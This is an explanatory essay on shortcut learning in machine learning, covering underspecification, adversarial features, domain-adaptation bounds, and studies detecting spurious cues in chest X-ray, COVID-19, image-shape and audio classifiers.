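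More data from P only strengthens the evidence for the background rule. In a sample of 100 photographs, the shape rule has about a 7% chance of making fewer errors than the background rule. With 1,000 photographs, the chance is below 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose the model receives photographs from a distribution Q in which the background matches the animal only half the time. The table shows how the photographs of cows change. Those of camels change the same way, with grass and sand swapped.

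| Background | Visible shape | Share under P | Share under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Cow | 85.5% | 45% |
| Grass | Camel | 9.5% | 5% |
| Sand | Cow | 4.5% | 45% |
| Sand | Camel | 0.5% | 5% |

The background rule's error rises from 5% to 50%, while the shape rule's error stays at 10%. A much smaller shift would also make the shape rule the better one, since the background only has to match less than 90% of the time. This does not contradict the VC bound, which limits only the error on P.

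*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information during deployment. This example fits that definition.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of case a structural failure. It cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photograph did not show, in which case the most accurate rule on P would use the marks. The marks would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

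A shortcut can lower the error on P even when the label depends on the intended feature alone. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression on inputs with two parts, such as a boat and its blue background. The label depended only on the boat, but the background correlated with the boat. To measure how much the model relied on the background, they replaced the boat with an unrelated object, kept the background, and calculated whether the model's output still varied with the original label.

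With enough data, ordinary least squares did not, on average, rely on the background. But developers often add a penalty on large weights because it reduces the error on new examples. This penalty tends to spread weight across correlated inputs, since two moderate weights are penalised less than one large one. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty that minimises error on P is in a range where the model relies on the background and a stronger penalty would increase that reliance. A developer who tunes the penalty for the best test score therefore gets a model that partly relies on the shortcut.

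### When the data cannot separate two rules

In other tasks, the intended rule is at least as accurate on P as the shortcut, but few examples distinguish them. Suppose the intended rule is always right and a shortcut disagrees with it on one example in 1,000. The chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no counterexample to the shortcut is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. When that happens, both rules fit the sample perfectly, and ERM can return either one. With about 3,000 examples, the chance of having no counterexample falls to 5%.

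Test accuracy is a poor way to detect such a small difference. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, it takes about 1.8 million examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that a single rule's measured error is within 0.1 percentage points of its risk. Under another distribution Q, the rare examples could be common, and if Q contained nothing else, the shortcut would always be wrong.

D'Amour and his co-authors call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules with about the same error on P. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early data determine this difference but not β or *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 1.2 with *D* = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per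 day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When the researchers fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting started.

They then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from another big image collection.

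The researchers compared the copies on ordinary test images and on stress tests designed to reveal how a model behaves under particular changes. Some stress tests used damaged versions of the ImageNet photographs. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

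| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones. If a mismatch between P and the stress test were the only problem, identically trained copies should have failed in the same way.

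Most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies, though. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated images, and the copies differed from that average by only a few points. Underspecification explains the differences between copies, but the experiment does not show how much of the shared drop it explains. It could explain more than those differences suggest, because changing the seed explores only a small part of the rules that training could have returned.

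The researchers found similar results elsewhere:

- **Language:** They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are. The scores correlated about equally well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then tested whether each version rated a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", as closer to one about a woman or one about a man. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the versions relied on gender to very different degrees.
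- **Eye disease:** Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.
- **Genetics:** They built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genes, choosing different representatives from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The models' accuracy on British test subjects was only weakly related to their accuracy on other subjects (a rank correlation of 0.135).

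The genetic models show that underspecification does not require a neural network. Underspecification also complicates comparisons between models, since one model may beat another only because of its random seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates how much more evidence this variation makes necessary to claim that one medical-imaging model outperforms another.

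### Predictive features that people cannot see

A person could notice a grassy background or an ink mark, but networks can also use features that people cannot see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model give the wrong answer. Researchers had often attributed them to flaws in the model or noise in the training data.

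*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that many of these changes affect features that do predict the label. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the label under P, and robust if it still does after the worst small change an adversary could make. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

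They tested this by building a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. It still looks like a dog to a person.
3. Label the changed image "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on these images only, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

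In one version, they chose each new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed swap, so every dog, for instance, became a "cat". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
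| Changed images, fixed swap | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed swap is the stronger test. A network that learned from the visible animals would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. The CIFAR-10 network instead scored 43.7%, more than four times the 10% expected from guessing. It must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also held for ordinary images.

The changes may also have added faint traces of the new class's visible features, which could explain the result with random labels. Gabriel Goh found that these traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. They are a less plausible explanation for the fixed swap, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong class.

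Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use predictive features, and a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from the kind that Ilyas and his co-authors studied.

Features that people cannot see count as shortcuts only because we want a model to give the same answer for images that look the same to us. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. We cannot tell from the accuracy figures, because the test images came from the same collections as the original training images.

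### What a guarantee needs when the distribution changes

The concern that the future may not resemble the past is as old as the law of large numbers. In 1703, Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz that records of past deaths would show how likely a young person is to outlive an old one. Leibniz replied that "new diseases attack mankind", so past deaths do not limit what can happen later. Shafer (2009) recounts this exchange in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* and questions whether many applications satisfy Vapnik's assumption of a single unchanging distribution.

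A guarantee for a changed distribution is possible, but it needs extra terms. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for a set of rules with VC dimension *h*. It uses *m* unlabelled inputs from P and another *m* from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every rule in the set:

risk on Q ≤ risk on P + ½*d* + 4√( [2*h* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)] / *m* ) + λ

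- The risk on P is the quantity that Vapnik's theory already bounds.
- The divergence, *d*, measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that matter to these rules. For any two rules, we can compare how often they disagree on inputs from P and on inputs from Q. The largest difference for any pair is ½*d*. Estimating it requires no labels.
- The square root allows for error in estimating *d* from a limited number of inputs.
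- For each rule, we can add its risk on P to its risk on Q. The smallest such sum is λ, so λ is small only if a single rule works well on both distributions.

In the cow and camel example, suppose that the set contains the background rule, the shape rule and their opposites, and that we have so many unlabelled photographs that the square-root term is negligible. The background and shape rules disagree on 14% of photographs from P and 50% of those from Q, so ½*d* is 36%. The shape rule has a risk of 10% on each distribution, so λ is 20%.

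| Rule | Risk on P | ½*d* | λ | Upper limit on risk under Q | Actual risk under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 36% | 20% | 61% | 50% |
| Shape | 10% | 36% | 20% | 66% | 10% |

Both limits are correct, but the shortcut has the lower one. The last three terms of the bound are the same for every rule in the set, so the rule with the lowest limit is the one with the lowest risk on P.

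Another difficulty is that λ depends on the labels in Q. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a meaningful guarantee needs some control over λ, which we generally can't estimate without labels from the test distribution.

With unlabelled photographs from Q, a learner could at least tell that something had changed, because the background and shape would conflict much more often, but not which feature had become unreliable. In an alternative to Q, the background could match the animal 90% of the time and the shape only 50%. The four combinations of background and shape are equally common in both cases, so the unlabelled data are the same. But the background rule is wrong 50% of the time under Q and 10% under the alternative, while the shape rule is wrong 10% of the time under Q and 50% under the alternative. For any rule based on these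 two features, the two error rates add up to at least 60%, so every learner must have an error rate of at least 30% in one of the two cases.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved more general results of this kind. They considered three assumptions:

- the inputs from P and Q are similar, so *d* is small;
- one rule works well on both distributions, so λ is small;
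- any particular input has the same label probabilities under P and Q, an assumption called covariate shift.

The first two assumptions together are enough for successful learning. If we drop either one, the remaining two assumptions are not enough. Then, for common sets of rules, whatever the learner and however many examples it gets, there is a task on which the learned rule has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time.

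One example from the literature uses evenly spaced points on a line. All the training inputs are odd-numbered points with the label 0, and all the deployment inputs are even-numbered points with the label 1. The covariate shift assumption holds because no point occurs in both sets. Each rule available to the learner divides the line at a threshold, and such rules become less able to distinguish the two sets of inputs as the points get closer together. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere makes no training errors but is wrong on every deployment input. The training data can't reveal this failure, because they would be identical if the even-numbered points had the label 0.

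Shafer is more optimistic about covariate shift. He argues that support vector machines can predict well even when the distribution of inputs varies, as long as the relation between features and labels stays fairly stable. His argument is compatible with the impossibility results, which concern worst-case guarantees. Those results matter most when there are many more possible inputs than training examples, as with photographs, because the inputs encountered in use may never have appeared in the training data.

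A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble inputs from Q. The impossibility paper includes two tasks with almost the same *d* and λ, where reweighting reduces the error from 100% to zero in one task and raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a newer approach, testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner must either return a rule with low risk on Q or reject the unlabelled sample from Q. This can require a lot of computation. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, the computation needed to learn flat boundaries in many dimensions grows at least as fast as the number of dimensions raised to a power. That power is inversely proportional to the permitted extra error.

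### Is the learner at fault?

One could argue that a learner that returns the background rule has succeeded, because the developer asked for the lowest error on P and no rule has a lower one. The rule is also useful if the background will continue to match the animal. Developers who want something else have to specify it. Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about invisible features, arguing that robust and interpretable models will require building human preferences into training. Geirhos and colleagues write that data alone rarely constrain a model enough and "cannot replace making assumptions".

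This argument holds for the cows and camels. A larger sample from P or a better training algorithm would still lead to the background rule. The developer has to add information that P does not contain, such as photographs from places with other backgrounds or a requirement that the model use the animal's shape.

It is much weaker when the intended rule is as accurate on P as the shortcut, because the intended rule then also satisfies the developer's request, and the learner's inductive bias, or chance, leads it to a different rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that this bias can favour the shortcut. In its artificial task, the intended feature is a combination of inputs and the spurious feature is simpler. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature comes to dominate during training and suppresses the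 intended one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) examines a case in which networks can rely on a shortcut even though the intended feature predicts the training labels perfectly and the shortcut does not.

If the shortcut is the best rule under P, avoiding it raises the error on P, from 5% to 10% in the example. If the task is underspecified, changing the learner may improve the model's behaviour on Q without raising the error on P. Developers can rarely tell the two cases apart by measuring the intended rule's risk directly, but they can retrain the model with different seeds. Large differences between the copies on a stress test are evidence of underspecification. If all the copies fail in the same way, the cause could be either P or a shared inductive bias.

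## How are shortcuts detected, and what has been found in image and medical systems?

Retraining a model with different random seeds can show that the training data don't fully determine its behaviour, but not which features it uses. Researchers identify those features by testing the model on data from a new source, changing one feature of the input at a time, or mapping which parts of an input affect the answer. They can also audit a dataset before training. Many of the best-documented cases of shortcut learning come from medical imaging, where hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and how they store images.

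### Testing on a new source

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined whether a network that detects pneumonia at one hospital also works at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained the same kind of convolutional network on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images, or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

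The table gives each network's AUC, which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the test images are from patients whose X-rays were not used to train that network.

| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
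|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on data from one hospital did worse on data from the other. They also scored lower in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but the difference was not statistically significant. The network trained on data from both hospitals did best on the pooled test, scoring 0.931, but scored 0.815 in Indiana.

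When tested on images from NIH or Mount Sinai alone, the network trained on both hospitals did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. It did better only when the test mixed images from the two. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images labelled with pneumonia and NIH supplied 80% of the images without that label. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

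The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore means that the pooled test had overstated how well the network could recognise pneumonia, not that pooling the data had made it worse. The network did better in Indiana than either of the other networks, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the difference could be chance.

To check that a network could tell the hospitals apart, the researchers trained one to do only that. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The researchers then varied how useful the hospital was for predicting pneumonia. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

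| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the external score fell. This is stronger evidence for a shortcut than the original comparison, because the researchers changed the correlation while keeping the image sources the same. The size of the fall in Indiana is uncertain, again because there were only 39 cases.

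Training and using a network at a single hospital would not avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

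A lower score at a new hospital can have causes other than a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, whereas in Indiana people assigned the labels by hand. Many Mount Sinai patients were also too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Either difference could change the score of a network that used only the lungs in the image.

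A model can also pass an external test while using a shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, which would work at any hospital where the patients have already been treated but fail on new patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

### The COVID-19 classifiers

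Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks from similar data. Their positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative images were ones the NIH had collected before the pandemic.

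Each source supplied only one of the two labels, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

The researchers then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer spurious correlations because the positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published them. These networks also did well on test images from their own dataset and badly on the other dataset. The negative images had come from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods, and these differences may have been enough to create a shortcut.

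They considered two other explanations. If the networks were too complex, smaller models should have done better in the new setting, but an older network and a logistic regression showed the same gap. The positive labels might also have meant different things. Images published in papers tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. Counting only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap.

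DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the remaining performance was partly due to shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at new hospitals. If more men than women in both datasets had COVID-19, using sex would raise the score in both. Patients' positions also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They inferred this from the availability of such shortcuts and did not measure how much of the remaining performance each one explained.

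### Changing one feature at a time

Two hospitals differ in many ways, so researchers cannot tell from a lower score at the second which feature caused the drop. They can narrow down the cause by editing the images.

An influential experiment of this kind tested whether image networks rely on shape or texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer to create images in which the two conflict, such as one with the outline of a boat and the surface texture of a chair. Whether a network classifies that image as a boat or a chair shows which feature it relied on.

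These images were made only from pictures of objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly, so that a failure to recognise an object or texture would not distort the results. Participants were told to click on the category they saw, with no mention of shape or texture. They mostly chose the shape, while the networks, all trained on ImageNet, tended to choose the texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks have an inherent bias towards texture.

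Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion and raise several objections to the experiment:

- The texture half of each image also carried colour and pieces of contour, so following it did not necessarily mean following texture.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from all over the image would therefore receive more evidence for the texture.
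- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each object, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

They also argue that forcing a network to choose between two conflicting cues measures the wrong thing, because the network may follow the more conspicuous cue in the test without depending on it in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree.

Their own experiment removed features instead of setting them against each other. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original images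 the people and networks kept.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

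Breaking up local shapes harmed performance far more than smoothing the texture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between 27.6% and 61.8% must come from how they were trained. CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, came closest to people on every edit except removing colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

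The comparison between shape and texture is less clear than the table suggests, because the edits were not equally strong. On 800 ImageNet pictures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the original shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture information. A filter that removed more texture might have done more damage, though stronger smoothing also blurs the edges. Modern training often includes pictures with patches cut out, which may have prepared some of the networks for shuffled pieces.

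Comparisons between people and networks are safer when both are tested on images edited the same way. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. So a network may depend more on local shape than on texture and still depend on texture much more than people do. The two papers' results can both be right, even though their titles contradict each other, because one experiment measured which cue a network follows when cues conflict and the other measured how much accuracy it loses without a cue.

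Newer networks also differ from people in how they respond to images with conflicting cues. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports a test of five leading networks on images rendered from 3D models. When the images showed only the outer contour and a conflicting texture, the networks chose the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People, who were told which of the two to name, identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The human figures can add up to more than 100% because they measure how well people can recognise each cue, while the networks' figures measure how often each cue determined the answer.

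### Leaving only the shape

Researchers can also test whether a feature is enough on its own by removing everything else. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, gave a trained network silhouettes, outline drawings and pictures of glass figurines. It recognised some of the silhouettes but none of the outlines or figurines. When they filled the silhouettes with textures from other objects, shape somewhat influenced how the network classified man-made objects but had little or no effect on how it classified animals. They suggested that the network uses local pieces of a contour but not the overall shape.

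A much larger comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks with widely varying architectures and training methods. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some images became solid black silhouettes, and others patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third version, many small copies of the object filled the picture, which kept the object's internal details but destroyed its typical outline.

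No network matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when shown only silhouettes. This agrees with the earlier finding by Baker and colleagues and extends it to many more kinds of network.

The study does not contradict CLIP's near-human scores in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues. Shuffling a picture in a 3 × 3 grid leaves large recognisable pieces, so a network can do well without using the overall shape, whereas a silhouette has no such pieces inside it. A comparison of existing networks cannot rule out that another architecture or training method would close the gap, although Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents it as structural and impossible to fix.

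Texture is a shortcut only if its link to the label will fail when the network is used, and none of these experiments shows that by itself. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on networks trained for other tasks and found that medical networks relied more on colour, while networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Both could be appropriate, since colour helps doctors identify skin diseases and many kinds of land have a characteristic texture. They also cite work in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted how well a network would generalise.

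### Explanation maps

Researchers need to suspect a particular feature before they can design an edit. An explanation map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, can suggest one. It marks each part of an input by how much that part contributed to the model's answer, usually as a coloured overlay on the image.

The standard example of successfully detecting a shortcut is *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses well on the usual test images. For many of the horse pictures, maps of which pixels influenced the classifier highlighted a copyright tag in the corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car,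 the classifier labelled the car a horse.

The map gave the researchers an idea of what the classifier was using, and they tested that idea by pasting the tag onto the car.

DeGrave and colleagues combined the two methods in the same way for COVID-19. They compared each X-ray with a varied set of COVID-negative ones, gradually changed one image into the other, and added up how strongly each pixel affected the output along the way. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, and laterality markers (letters or tokens that show the patient's left or right side).

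They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive X-rays, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

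They also trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look like they came from the positive collection, and the reverse. It changed the brightness of the lungs, which is consistent with real signs of COVID-19, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image. This method can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. The COVID-19 classifiers usually changed their answers for the altered images, but this did not show which features mattered, because several had changed together.

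In an October 2026 study of titanium alloys, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University found a similar problem outside medicine. They used X-ray diffraction, which reveals a material's crystal structure from the angles at which it scatters X-rays, and trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal forms in an alloy. Both networks had already learned from ordinary photographs, and one had also learned from simulated diffraction patterns, before the researchers trained them on 250 real patterns.

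Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reports that the two networks had similarly high accuracy in conventional tests. Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the first relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on the diffraction peaks a physicist would use. The simulated patterns seem to have led the second network to use the relevant signal, but a comparison of two networks on one alloy cannot show how often this would work.

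### Can a map reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

In the horse and COVID-19 examples, the highlighted features were objects that a person could recognise as irrelevant. Other shortcuts do not appear on a map as recognisable objects. When Zech and colleagues mapped which parts of an X-ray revealed that it came from NIH, the laterality marker was particularly influential, but the network could identify the hospital without it. They divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The network may have used slight differences in image processing or compression throughout the image. A map of such a network could highlight the lungs even if the network was not using any sign of disease there.

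In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models on data with known spurious features and tested whether several explanation methods would reveal those features to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the feature was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some explanation maps also suggested that a model relied on a spurious feature when it did not.

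One remedy is to look for patterns across many maps, since a single map is easy to misread. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method for this called SpRAy. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes it as grouping the maps from a whole dataset to find recurring strategies. Bolaños and colleagues developed a similar method for sound and tested it on shortcuts they had planted.

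They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. For each kind, they made one training set in which it always occurred together with another sound, such as applause with laughter, and one in which the second sound was absent. They then followed these steps:

1. Silence different parts of a recording to find out which parts affect the classifier's answer.
2. Keep the most influential tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
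3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
4. Ask a language model to find descriptions that recur across 30 recordings, and keep those that at least three of the six models support.

The language models were not told which shortcut to look for. The table shows the accuracy of the classifiers trained with the second sound, when that sound was present and when it was missing, and the main descriptions the method produced. Accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the target sound and the accuracy on all other sounds.

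| Target and accompanying sound | Accuracy with the second sound | Accuracy without it | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

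The drop in accuracy was statistically significant for the first four pairs, so those classifiers had learned a shortcut. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts and described the other, wind, only as a "continuous sound". It did not mention a clock for the fifth classifier, which had not learned to use that sound. This result is better than expected from the work of Adebayo and colleagues, but there were only five cases, and the shortcuts were sounds with ordinary names. A faint electronic hum from a particular microphone would be harder to describe.

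### Auditing the data before training

The methods so far need a trained model, but researchers can also look for possible shortcuts in the data itself. A feature can become a shortcut only if it helps to predict the label and the model can detect it in the input. The pneumonia study showed that the hospital met both conditions, since pneumonia rates differed between hospitals and the hospital could be identified from the X-rays.

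Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing) to find likely shortcuts in datasets. Utility is how much an attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how easily it can be recovered from the image or text. An attribute that scores highly on both is a likely shortcut. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that the researchers tried it on a set of medical images and on health records used to study stigmatising language by doctors. In the images, the highest-risk attributes were image height and width and the year of collection. In the records, the doctor's clinical specialty carried a higher risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

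A developer who checked only for demographic bias would have overlooked these attributes. Image size, for example, can reveal which clinic took a picture. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins gives the example of a dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The two clinics use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often places a ruler beside a growth to track its size. A network could learn to associate both the ruler and the camera with cancer, and neither would help it classify a photograph from a patient's phone. Doctors' ink marks have already caused similar errors. One classifier produced 40% more false positives when they were present.

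Other tools look for particular properties of chest X-rays. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a sharpness detector can tell images with COVID-19 from those without it, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that dataset. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents AutoQC, a free tool that computes statistics for large collections of X-rays and flags images for a person to check.

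Photoacoustic imaging sends light into the body and records the ultrasound that returns. Yesil (2026), in *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy*, summarises a study in *Scientific Reports* that used photoacoustic images from four devices and two groups of patients with peripheral artery disease. Networks identified with 100% accuracy which device had produced an image, even among devices of the same model. When the researchers let the choice of device correlate with the patients' health, the disease-detection networks used the device as a shortcut. These results suggest that recording a scanner's manufacturer and model would not be enough for an audit, because each machine leaves its own traces in the images.

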